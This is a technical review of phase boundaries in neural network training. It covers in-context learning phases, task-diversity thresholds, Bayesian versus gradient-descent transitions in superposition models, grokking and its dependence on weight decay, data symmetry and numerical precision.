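The length of the input sequence, or context length, is a third axis, and changing it doesn't require retraining the network. With 32 training chains, a well-trained network's error on a new chain rises and then falls as the sequence gets longer. With a short sequence, the network mostly uses bigram retrieval. More evidence leads it to settle on a single training chain, which is usually a worse match for the new chain than the average of all the training chains, so the error rises. With a longer sequence, the network relies more on unigram inference and the error falls.

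Design choices also move the boundaries. A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains instead of 64 for bigram inference to appear. With only two states per chain, bigram inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. When each input token represented a transition instead of a single state, the unigram retrieval phase disappeared.

When Park and colleagues varied the width of networks and trained each for the same number of steps, larger networks seemed better at in-context learning on new chains. When they instead gave every network the same amount of computation, so that smaller networks trained for more steps, smaller networks developed bigram inference more readily. Larger networks learn more per step, so the first comparison mixed the effect of size with that of training progress.

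### The task-diversity threshold

The change from retrieval to inference as chains are added reproduces a result from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023). They trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, and the network receives up to 16 inputs with their noisy weighted sums and has to predict the sum for the next input.

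The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training and compared each network with two ideal methods. The first averages the training tasks according to how well they fit the examples. The second is ridge regression, which here is best for tasks drawn from the full range of possibilities. With up to about 64 tasks, networks matched the first method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they approached ridge regression.

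This change looked gradual, but the effect of more training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences moved networks away from ridge regression below the threshold and closer to it above. Raventós and colleagues conclude that the transition would become perfectly sharp with unlimited data per task. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a task and fell as weight decay increased. In small networks, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks and didn't move when training lasted four times as long.

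*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) finds the threshold with another method, predictive Monte Carlo, which estimates the distribution over tasks that a transformer's predictions imply. As the number of tasks grew, this distribution moved from the memorizing ideal to the generalizing one. This happened in regression, Markov chains, and a simpler problem of estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In all three, networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalized first and memorized later.

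Adding tasks also leaves less training data for each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates these two changes by varying the number of less common tasks while keeping each one's share of the training data the same. The networks kept using retrieval at every number tested, up to 256, so the reduction in data per task caused the transition in that setup.

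### Trading loss against complexity

Park and colleagues observed their phase boundaries without deriving them. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the boundary between memorizing and generalizing from each strategy's loss and complexity. They tested their theory on the urn problem, linear regression, and a classification task.

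Suppose that a network is choosing between two explanations of its training data, as a statistician would. The memorizing strategy predicts the data better, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. But the memorizing strategy has to store every task, so it is more complex, and the theory assumes that networks start with a preference for simple strategies. For $D$ tasks and $t$ training steps, the balance between the strategies is

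$$\eta = \gamma\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G(D)^\beta\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the difference between the two strategies' losses on the training tasks, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of memorizing and generalizing. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each complexity by compressing the strategy's code and data and taking the smallest file size. The predicted output is a mixture of the two strategies, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on memorizing.

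The boundary is at $\eta = 0$, where the two weights are equal. Solving for the training time gives

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make memorizing more complex and can also reduce its advantage in loss. Both changes delay the switch. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity difference and halving the loss difference would make $t^*$ 16 times longer. The theory therefore predicts that the time until generalization fades will grow faster than the number of tasks. Trained networks followed this prediction, except at the last two switches observed.

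Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs. The fitted theory also predicted the outputs for other combinations of tasks and training steps. It matched the networks closely across 72 maps with different widths, context lengths and task sizes, explaining on average 97% of the variance in regression.

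The theory gives the shape of the boundary, but its position is largely set by fitting. In wider networks, for instance, the boundary moves towards more memorization, and the fitted $\beta$ falls. Wurgaft and colleagues interpret this as a weaker penalty on complexity. But they infer this from the outputs the penalty is supposed to explain, so the theory describes the effect of width without predicting it. They also acknowledge that file size is a crude measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

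*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence from a simple statistical model of documents and their topics. The excess loss of the specialised solution, which is tuned to the training tasks, is proportional to the number of parameters in the data-generating process divided by the number of training tokens. Above a threshold number of tasks, this loss falls slowly enough for the in-context solution to appear first. The specialised solution then replaces it after a period that grows with the number of tasks.

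### From position to meaning

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, derived a boundary between two mechanisms without fitting any constants to trained networks. Their model is a single attention layer that can mix the words of a sentence based on their positions (positional attention) or their meanings (semantic attention). The target it learns combines both, with a share $\omega$ for position and $1-\omega$ for meaning.

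The derivation uses sentences of two words, each represented by a random vector with $d$ dimensions. Two order parameters describe the trained weights:

- $m$ measures their overlap with the vectors that encode position.
- $\theta$ measures their overlap with the target's semantic weights.

Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss. In one, $m$ is positive and $\theta$ is zero, so attention is partly positional. In the other, $\theta$ is positive and $m$ is zero, so attention is semantic. They calculated the loss at each minimum when $d$ and the number of training sentences $n$ are both very large and the ratio $n/d$ is fixed. For a considerable range of $\omega$, the positional minimum has the lower loss when $n/d$ is small, and the semantic minimum has the lower loss above a critical value of $n/d$. This critical value rises with $\omega$, because detecting the role of meaning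 takes more data when meaning matters less.

One solution replaces the other as the better one, as in a first-order transition. With 1,000 dimensions, gradient descent gave losses and overlaps close to the calculated ones, but only because the researchers started it near the relevant minimum. To reach the semantic minimum, they started from the target's own weights. From random starting weights, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in another. The calculation therefore identifies the better mechanism, but not always the one a network will learn.

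A change of mechanism does not immediately make attention the best method. Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear layer that can only use position. In the example they studied most closely, the linear layer was more accurate throughout the positional phase, and the attention layer overtook it only once there was enough data for semantic attention. In every case they examined, the attention layer overtook the linear layer at or above the critical value of $n/d$.

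In this model, the weights define the phases, so there is no need to infer the mechanism from outputs. This is possible because the model is so simple, with only one layer, one attention head, and a single set of weights where transformers normally have two.

### Looking for the circuits

In retrieval phases, Park and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the training chains from individual neurons in their transformers. With 4 training chains, the average error was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for chains the network had never seen. The errors were 0.11 and 0.13 with 64 training chains, and 0.17 and 0.18 with 2,048. This is good evidence that the network stores the chains when there are few of them, but the evidence weakens quickly as the number of chains grows. The attention patterns also matched the proposed algorithms, but Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they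 did not test whether those patterns cause the predictions.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) ran such a test on the same task. They reproduced the four phases from the networks' predictions, then found that measurements of attention alone produced the same phase diagram. They traced a separate circuit for each phase by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. With minor changes, networks restricted to these circuits kept much of their performance.

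Bigram inference uses an induction head, a well-known circuit made of two attention layers. The first layer passes on information about the previous state, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. For bigram retrieval, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence that identifies the chain, and later layers use it to produce that chain's probabilities. The second attention layer concentrates on a few positions in bigram inference and spreads over many in bigram retrieval.

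Gibson and colleagues also found two boundaries along the axis for the number of chains. At the lower one, the retrieval and inference circuits develop about equally fast, and above it inference appears first. At the upper one, the network becomes unable to store and retrieve the chains reliably. Between the two, bigram inference lasts for a time roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(D_2 - D)^2},$$

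where $D$ is the number of chains and $D_2$ is the upper boundary. If $D_2$ were 1,000, for example, going from 800 chains to 900 would make bigram inference last four times as long. Above $D_2$, it should last indefinitely.

Researchers disagree about whether such an upper limit exists. Raventós and colleagues also think that networks trained on enough tasks keep generalizing, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks move slowly towards memorizing. In their formula, the switch comes arbitrarily late only as the difference between the two strategies' losses approaches zero. A limited capacity for storing tasks could explain a permanent limit, but in a finite training run it is hard to tell a switch that never comes from one that comes very late.

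The circuits make the match between phases and algorithms much more convincing, but they also show how predictions can mislead about which algorithm a network uses. With many chains, networks early in training resemble both unigram inference and unigram retrieval, because both assign nearly the same probability to every state. In a simplified model of the retrieval circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that some designs can also perform bigram inference. A network with an induction head and one with a retrieval-type circuit could therefore make the same ideal predictions on new chains.

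## Does the boundary belong to the best solution or to the training run?

Many of the boundaries so far are hard to interpret because a single map can mix up three kinds of boundary:

| Boundary | What changes there | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-loss | The solution with the lowest loss | The data, the network and any penalty on its weights |
| Bayesian | The kind of solution a Bayesian learner finds most probable | Also the number of examples and how precisely each solution fixes the weights |
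| Fixed-budget | The kind of solution that runs have reached when training stops | Also the starting weights, the learning rate and the number of steps |

The hand-derived superposition boundary is a lowest-loss boundary, while most maps of grokking show fixed-budget boundaries. The Bayesian boundary is an intermediate case because it does not depend on the training process but can still favour a solution with a higher loss.

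### How a Bayesian learner weighs loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. After $n$ examples, the probability of a setting $w$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L$ is the average loss per example. The total probability of one kind of solution therefore depends on how well it fits and on how many settings fit almost as well.

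Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, calculates this total for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. In outline:

1. The best setting of a given kind has loss $L$ and contributes a factor of $e^{-nL}$.
2. Other settings count almost as much if their loss is within about $1/n$ of that. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped minimum, loss rises with the square of the distance, so each weight that affects the loss must be within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its best value. With $d$ such weights, the volume of good settings shrinks as $n^{-d/2}$.
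3. Weights that can vary without changing the loss don't shrink the volume. In general, the volume shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. In simple cases it is half the number of weights that the solution pins down, and it serves as a measure of complexity.
4. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

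The kind of solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a simple solution with a higher loss can be the most probable when there are few examples, but a more complex solution that fits better eventually overtakes it as examples are added.

Suppose the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its $\lambda$ is higher by 2. The free energies are equal when $0.01n = 2\log n$, at about $n = 1{,}460$.

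| Examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss | Cost of the complex solution's extra complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 1,700 to 1 for the simple one |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 45 to 1 for the simple one |
| 1,460 | 14.6 | 14.6 | Even |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 120 to 1 for the complex one |

The complex solution has the lower loss everywhere along this axis, so there is no lowest-loss boundary. The Bayesian boundary is also a crossover, because the odds shift from 10 to 1 for one solution to 10 to 1 for the other over a range of about 500 examples.

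### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues tested this theory in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Their network had six features and two dimensions, and they studied it in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. Regular polygons of feature directions are critical points of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction and training can stall. The pentagon stores five of the six features, and the hexagon stores all six.

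| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, $L$ | 0.0687 | 0.0482 |
| Complexity, $\lambda$ | 7 | 8.5 |
| Constant from the prior | 3.62 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's $\lambda$ is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three more parameters, the two weights and the bias of the sixth feature. The prior adds a constant to each free energy, and this constant is larger for the hexagon because the prior favours small weights and the hexagon needs longer feature vectors than the pentagon. With these values, the free energies cross at $n = 601$. Without the constants, they would cross at about 445, so the constants matter at these sample sizes even though they become negligible as $n$ grows.

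Chen and colleagues then sampled settings of the weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each sample size, and counted the corners of the resulting shapes. Hexagons overtook pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is good support for the formula, which is only guaranteed to hold for very large $n$. Below about 400 examples, many samples were hard to classify, so the comparison is less reliable there.

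### What gradient descent did

Gradient descent behaved differently in the same model. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, starting them near a square, which stores four features. The loss went through long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and each plateau matched a known critical point. The longest sequence passed through two versions of the square, then a pentagon, then a pentagon with a different bias for the missing feature. The estimated complexity rose with each drop in the loss.

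No run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. With 1,000 examples, the free energies imply that the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon, so a Bayesian learner would almost never choose the pentagon. Gradient descent can stay at the pentagon because it moves through the weights in small steps and may have to cross a region of higher loss to reach the hexagon. Chen and colleagues allow that a jump from pentagon to hexagon may occur with a low probability at each step.

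They propose that every jump in training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions at some number of examples. For the jump from a square to a pentagon, the formula puts that transition at about 380 examples. They found likely antecedents for all but two of the observed jumps, and the evidence on those two was inconclusive. Not every Bayesian transition has a matching jump in training, as the missing jump to the hexagon shows, so we can't use a calculated Bayesian boundary to predict where training will change.

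In a follow-up, Neubauer and Assis examined lower sparsities. At each of ten sparsities, they trained 200 networks from each of two starting states, a hexagon and a square with random noise. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the hexagon had the lowest loss, but networks that started from a square rarely found it. At 0.993, the best of the 200 that started from a square ended as a pentagon. The lowest-loss shape was a pentagon at a sparsity of 0.938 and a square at 0.811.

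A map based only on networks that started as squares would therefore misplace the edge of the hexagon region or miss the region entirely. Many of these networks had dead neurons, which began with small weights and a large negative bias and never changed. In a few extra runs, a learning rate ten times higher produced hexagons more often, so the boundary between shapes would also move with the learning rate. Networks did not always keep the shape they started with, though. At 0.811, some hexagons turned into squares.

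The two studies' boundaries aren't directly comparable, because Neubauer and Assis used features that are either 0 or 1, while Chen and colleagues used evenly spread values. Neubauer and Assis's best hexagon has vectors of length $\sqrt{2}$ and biases of −1. When one feature is active, its own output is $2 - 1 = 1$, its two neighbours' outputs are $1 - 1 = 0$, and the ReLU sets the other three, which are negative, to 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. With Chen and colleagues' values, the same hexagon would have a loss of 0.083, which is worse than the pentagon's.

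### Superposition that longer training removed

Training can also stop before a network reaches a solution. The clearest example comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which repeated the superposition experiments with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so a fully trained network does not need superposition. Yet after 1,500 steps, about 8% of features shared dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% did at 0.99. After 8,000 steps, none did at either sparsity, and the loss was close to zero.

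The model learns rare features slowly because a feature adds nothing to its own reconstruction error when it is absent, so its weights get few useful corrections. At a sparsity of 0.99, a feature appears in one input in a hundred, or about 15 times per batch position over 1,500 steps. At a sparsity of 0.95, it appears about 75 times. Training for 8,000 steps raises the count at 0.99 to about 80. With a fixed number of steps, the sparse side of the map therefore gets much less effective training than the dense side.

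This error is easy to mistake for confirmation of the theory, because sparse features are also the ones that should be in superposition. The error was detectable in the audit only because the right answer was known for 20 features. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, some sharing is expected, and the final weights alone wouldn't show how much of it would disappear with more training. Making the training budget proportional to $1/(1-S)$ would give features equal exposure across the map, but researchers would still need to check that the results had stopped changing.

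### Does weight decay move the boundary?

Training time also explains an apparent conflict in the work on grokking. The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues predicts that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on weight decay, but in sweeps with a fixed number of training steps, the boundary does depend on it.

Both can be right, because the theory concerns the solution that training eventually reaches, while a sweep also depends on how long training takes to reach it. Grokking time is roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, and Varma and colleagues note that it rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. They expect the true critical dataset size to be well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking.

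As a simple invented example, suppose that the critical size is 1,000 examples and that a network with $D$ examples and weight decay $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$ generalizes after

$$t = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{\lambda_{\text{wd}}\,(D - 1{,}000)}$$

steps. The smallest dataset on which it generalizes before training stops is then:

| Weight decay | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
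| 1 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 1,001 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |

The boundary varies with weight decay in every column, but all three rows approach 1,000 as training gets longer. The equilibrium boundary, which is this limit, therefore doesn't depend on weight decay. Making weight decay ten times stronger has the same effect on the boundary as training ten times longer, as in the spectral theory's formula for the finite-time boundary.

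The ungrokking experiments come closer to testing the equilibrium prediction, because networks that have already generalized and then lose some of their data settle much faster than new networks do. The near-identical curves at different weight decays are therefore evidence for the efficiency theory. The dependence on weight decay found in fixed-budget sweeps is evidence against it only if the boundaries stay apart as training gets longer.

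However, the equilibrium boundary can't be independent of weight decay for every network or every strength of decay. Very strong decay stops a network from fitting its data at all. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* calculates the behaviour of a single-layer network that learns from noisy examples, and finds that generalization changes suddenly between good and poor at a critical number of examples, and that this number depends on weight decay. Longer training would not remove that dependence, so the effect of weight decay on the equilibrium boundary has to be worked out separately for each model.

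### Starting from a different state

The ungrokking and semi-grokking thresholds differ by about a factor of two, even though both come from modular addition. A similar gap in physics, called hysteresis, appears when a material changes state at one temperature on heating and at another on cooling.

A network with only three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that it multiplies its input by $w_1w_2w_3$, that the right answer is the input itself, and that a penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps the weights small. If the three weights are equal, the loss is

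$$(1 - w^3)^2 + 3\gamma w^2.$$

At $w = 0$, the network outputs nothing and its loss is 1. This useless solution is a local minimum for every positive $\gamma$. Increasing $w$ slightly improves the fit by about $2w^3$ but costs $3\gamma w^2$, which is larger when $w$ is small. A useful solution exists as a second local minimum when $\gamma$ is below 0.472, and it has the lower loss when $\gamma$ is below 0.397. The boundary therefore depends on how the experiment is run:

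- The lowest-loss boundary is at 0.397.
- If a trained network continues training while $\gamma$ slowly rises, it keeps the useful solution until 0.472.
- If new networks start with small weights, they can end up with the useless solution even when $\gamma$ is well below 0.397. At $\gamma = 0.3$, this happens if the weights start below about 0.31.

With only two weights, the benefit and the penalty both grow as $w^2$, so the useless solution stops being a minimum at $\gamma = 1$ and the output grows smoothly as $\gamma$ falls further, without hysteresis. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) derives the same contrast for larger linear networks. The lowest-loss solution changes continuously with weight decay in networks with one hidden layer, but jumps in deeper ones.

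*Geometry of Learning* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2025) reports hysteresis in networks with two hidden layers of nonlinear units. In one set of runs, each network started from the weights of the previous one, which had trained with slightly weaker regularization. In the other set, every network started from new random weights. The randomly initialized networks collapsed to the useless solution at a lower regularization strength, as in the three-weight example. Near that boundary, at the same setting, some collapsed and others learned the task.

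*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) calculates a critical regularization strength from the local shape of the loss. It notes that training typically changes at a higher strength, which depends on the learning rate, the training algorithm and the starting weights. Even an exact calculation of the loss can therefore give a different boundary from the one observed in an experiment.

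Sweeping a setting in both directions is a practical way to check whether the starting state affects the boundary. If both sweeps give the same boundary, the starting state probably matters little. If they give different boundaries, the one where the lowest-loss solution changes may lie between them, as it does in the three-weight example when the starting weights are small.

### Averaging over runs

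When runs at the same setting end in different solutions, an average can hide the difference. If half the networks in a cell store a feature with length 1 and the other half drop it, the average length is 0.5, although no network stores the feature at that length. This average may change smoothly across neighbouring cells. A histogram of the individual networks would show two groups.

Selecting runs also moves the boundary. If each run has a 20% chance of finding the better solution, a map of the majority outcome shows the worse one, while a map of the best of ten runs shows the better one 89% of the time. The majority map changes colour where the chance of success is 50%, and the best-of-ten map changes where it is about 7%. The best-of-ten map is therefore closer to the lowest-loss boundary, but the majority map more accurately shows the likely result of a single run. Elhage and colleagues'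 average of the best nine runs out of ten falls between the two.

Averaging runs at the same epoch can cause a similar problem. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), networks of different sizes grokked at times that varied by a factor of ten. The paper tracks a measure of training that falls below 1 as a network groks. Averaging the runs at fixed epochs hid this crossing, because some networks had grokked and others had not. The crossing reappeared when the runs were aligned by grokking time.

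### Finite size

A boundary in a small system is usually blurred and may shift as the system grows. Physicists therefore compare several sizes, but for neural networks they first have to choose which size to vary. Adding neurons to a network changes the solutions it can represent. Bi and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and enlarged the task by increasing the prime $p$ in modular addition.

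Their main test uses a quantity called the Binder cumulant,

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where $m$ is the order parameter and the angle brackets denote averages over the 50 random starts at each setting. Multiplying every $m$ by the same number leaves $U$ unchanged, so it reflects the shape of the distribution and not its scale. If there is a true transition, the curves of $U$ against the data fraction for different primes should cross at nearly the same point. The crossings were spread over 0.057 in the broad sweep and only 0.019 in the finer one. The variation between runs also had a peak that kept growing with $p$, whereas in a crossover it should level off.

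Mixed evidence left the type of transition unresolved. For the two largest primes, $U$ dipped below zero, as it can in a first-order transition, but the individual runs did not split into two groups. All 50 runs at each setting used the same training pairs, so the tests don't measure how much the boundary varies between random samples of the data.

A boundary that sharpens with size could still be a fixed-budget boundary. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats $p$ as the size and predicts that the spread of grokking times, suitably rescaled, shrinks as $p$ grows. If so, more of the runs at a given setting would grok on the same side of any step limit, and the boundary would look sharper even if it were not an equilibrium boundary. Repeating Bi and colleagues' comparison with limits other than 40,000 steps would show whether the crossing point stays near 0.4.

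### What a report needs to state

To make a boundary interpretable, researchers need to report at least the following:

- The stopping rule, and how far the boundary moves when training lasts several times longer.
- The starting weights, including their scale and whether each network starts fresh or from an earlier one.
- The learning rate, weight decay, batch size and optimizer, even when they are not on the axes, because they affect how far training gets.
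- The number of runs in each cell, the share that reached each kind of solution, and any runs left out.
- The sizes of the network and the task, with results for several sizes if the researchers claim a true phase transition.
- For a calculated boundary, the candidate solutions and whether the calculation compares their losses or their free energies.
- The order parameter and its cutoffs. In the audit's most extreme cell, with 160 features in 20 dimensions, each feature had about 0.08 of a dimension. A cutoff of 0.1 would have counted them all as dropped, but their average squared length was 1.40, so the network was storing every one.

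## Is the swept condition the cause?

Even a carefully reported boundary can be plotted against a setting that isn't the underlying cause, because changing one setting usually changes several other things too. In the quadratic superposition network, for example, sparsity acts only through the fourth moment of the features, and in phase diagrams of grokking, learning rate and weight decay act largely through their product. The data fraction and weight decay itself may also be proxies for other variables.

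### The same number of examples, split differently

Addition gives the same answer in either order, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are two examples of one fact. A random split often puts one of them in the training set and the other in the test set. Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, first with a random split and then with a symmetric split, which kept each pair and its reverse in the same set. The network, the training settings and the number of examples stayed the same.

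The network grokked with the random split, but with the symmetric split its accuracy on the held-out half stayed low for all 150,000 epochs. This happened with ten random seeds and different splits. Tian and colleagues call this anti-grokking, but Prakash and Martin use that term for the late collapse of a network that has already generalized.

If each example enters a random training set with probability $f$, both members of a mirrored pair stay out with probability $(1-f)^2$. The training set therefore contains at least one version of a share

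$$1 - (1-f)^2$$

of the unordered pairs, which is called its coverage. Half the data covers 75% of them. The symmetric split always includes both versions or neither, so it covers only 50%. A random split would have the same coverage with about 29% of the data. (These figures ignore pairs such as (4, 4), which are their own mirror images.)

Tian and colleagues then kept fewer of the pairs together, while still training on half the examples, and grokking gradually returned. They compared these networks with others trained on random splits of different sizes:

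| Split | Examples used | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 64% | Incomplete |
| Random | 45% | 70% | Clear |
| Random | 50% | 75% | Clear |
| All pairs kept together | 50% | 50% | None |
| 70% of pairs kept together | 50% | 65% | Incomplete |
| 60% of pairs kept together | 50% | 68% | Clear |

In both series, the change comes at about two-thirds coverage. The experiment is therefore evidence for a threshold in coverage and against one in the raw number of examples.

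This correction can fit both theories of the critical dataset size. In Liu and colleagues' toy addition task, the order of the two numbers already doesn't matter, so a mirror image would add no new equation. In the efficiency theory, a memorizing circuit that treats its two inputs alike can store both versions of a fact as efficiently as one, so its efficiency would also depend on coverage. If the circuit treats them differently, storing the second version makes it less efficient, and coverage alone won't determine the threshold.

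Mirror images also affect what test accuracy measures. With a random half split, about half of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. A network that memorized its training examples and learned only that order doesn't matter would get about half the test right. With the symmetric split, the same network would do no better than chance. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes learning such symmetries as a separate stage, between memorizing the examples and arranging the numbers geometrically.

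Some networks have this symmetry built in. The fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) add the learned vectors for the two numbers before processing them, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are the same input. When training uses a random 20% of the pairs, about a fifth of the test pairs are effectively training examples.

### No grokking, or just later?

Grokking did not happen within 150,000 epochs in the ten runs, but it might have happened with longer training. Near the critical dataset size, other networks have taken millions of epochs to generalize. Tian and colleagues also used no weight decay and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak during training, both of which may slow late progress.

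Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, got a different result using weight decay and another optimizer. They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 61, using about 55% of the pairs. If (a, b) was in the training set, so was its mirror image (b, a). Nine of ten runs met their criteria for late generalization, which included a final test accuracy of at least 99%. In another experiment, they trained on a random 20% of the pairs modulo 113, which covers only 36% of the unordered pairs. All ten runs generalized, even to pairs whose mirror images were also missing from the training set.

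A symmetric split therefore doesn't always prevent generalization, and neither does coverage well below two-thirds. The threshold Tian and colleagues found probably depends on their network and training budget. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, so the most useful next step would be to train on the original symmetric split for longer and with some weight decay.

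### Coverage or symmetry?

The symmetric split is also unusual in that swapping the two numbers in every training example leaves the training set unchanged. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) found in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* that this symmetry can block generalization even when coverage is almost complete.

They used a recursive feature machine, which learns features but is not a neural network. It fits the training data with a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. It then adjusts the kernel to emphasize the input directions that most affect its predictions, and repeats both steps.

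Tomàs and colleagues trained a kernel machine on every sum modulo 61 except the 61 doubles, such as 4 + 4, which they kept for the test. Although this was 98% of the data, the machine got none of the doubles right. When they moved one random training example to the test set, accuracy rose to 98%. Moving examples in mirrored pairs, which preserves the symmetry, left accuracy near zero however many they moved. With a different kernel, they had to move 200 random examples to reach 91%.

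Coverage can't explain this, because removing training examples never increases it. But symmetry can't fully explain the transformer results either. When Tian and colleagues kept 70% of the pairs together, about 1,400 others were divided between the two sides. The training set was therefore far from symmetric, yet grokking was still incomplete. In addition, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers generalized from a symmetric training set.

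For transformers, coverage seems the better explanation so far. A cleaner test would be to train on 75% of the examples, keeping every mirrored pair together. Coverage would be 75%, as in the random half split, but the training set would be symmetric. The network should generalize if coverage is what matters and fail if symmetry prevents generalization.

### Overlapping regions of low loss

Tian and colleagues designed the symmetric split to test their theory about regions of weight settings. For a dataset $D$, the low-loss region is the set of all weights $\theta$ with

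$$L(\theta, D) \le L_{\text{th}},$$

where $L_{\text{th}}$ is a chosen threshold. The training set defines one region and the test set another. A network that has generalized is in the overlap.

On this theory, a network groks when it first enters a part of the training region outside the overlap and later drifts into the overlap. It can keep moving because its training loss is still falling. In the ordinary grokking run, this loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between when the network fit the training set and when it generalized.

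Tian and colleagues call the mismatch between the two regions the primary cause of grokking. They treat learning rate and weight decay as secondary because these only affect the route that training takes. Part of this claim is true by definition. If every setting of the weights that fits the training set also fits the test set, a network can't fit the training set long before it fits the test set. The other part, how the regions change with the data, needs evidence.

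Their sweeps over growing datasets give indirect evidence. They interpret the shift from memorization to comprehension on their maps as better alignment between the regions. But alignment is supposed to explain this same shift, and faster learning could also produce it. They did not measure the volume of either region, because integrating over so many weights is infeasible.

As a substitute, Tian and colleagues trained networks to lower the training loss while raising the test loss. On the smallest dataset, this easily produced networks with near-perfect training accuracy and almost no test accuracy. On the largest, both accuracies ended near zero. Solutions that fit only the training set may have become rare, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the networks may just have become harder to train.

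The mismatch alone doesn't explain why the symmetric split fails, either. To explain that, the theory also needs the condition that the training set contains enough information about the task. Coverage serves as a rough measure of this information. Most of the explanation of the experiment comes from coverage, which is easy to calculate, unlike the volume of a region.

### Weight decay and rounding errors

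Weight decay isn't necessary for grokking, although networks trained without it often never generalize. Tian and colleagues' networks grokked on the random split without weight decay, but they used dropout. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked, and the norm of its weights increased during training. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay persists without weight decay. Regularization determines whether that model can reach a given test accuracy.

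Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many failures without weight decay to rounding errors. Most networks that choose between answers turn their scores $z_k$ into probabilities with a function called softmax. If $y$ is the right answer, the loss on an example is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

1. Once the network gets every training example right, it can lower this loss by scaling up all its scores, which changes none of its answers.
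2. As the scores grow, the terms for wrong answers become tiny compared with the term for the right one. If the right answer leads by $m$, each wrong answer adds at most $e^{-m}$ times as much to the sum.
3. Computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits, or about seven significant digits. When $m$ exceeds about 16.6, $e^{-m}$ is below 0.00000006, and adding it to 1 leaves exactly 1.
4. The computed loss is then zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score up. If this happens on enough examples, the network stops improving.

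Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Weight decay helps prevent it by keeping the weights, and therefore the scores, from growing too large.

They tested this explanation by changing the arithmetic while keeping weight decay at zero. On addition modulo 113 with fairly large training sets, test accuracy started to rise and then stopped when the collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. With only 40% of the pairs in the training set, the extra precision was not enough. The network grokked when they replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, and the norm of its weights rose substantially during grokking.

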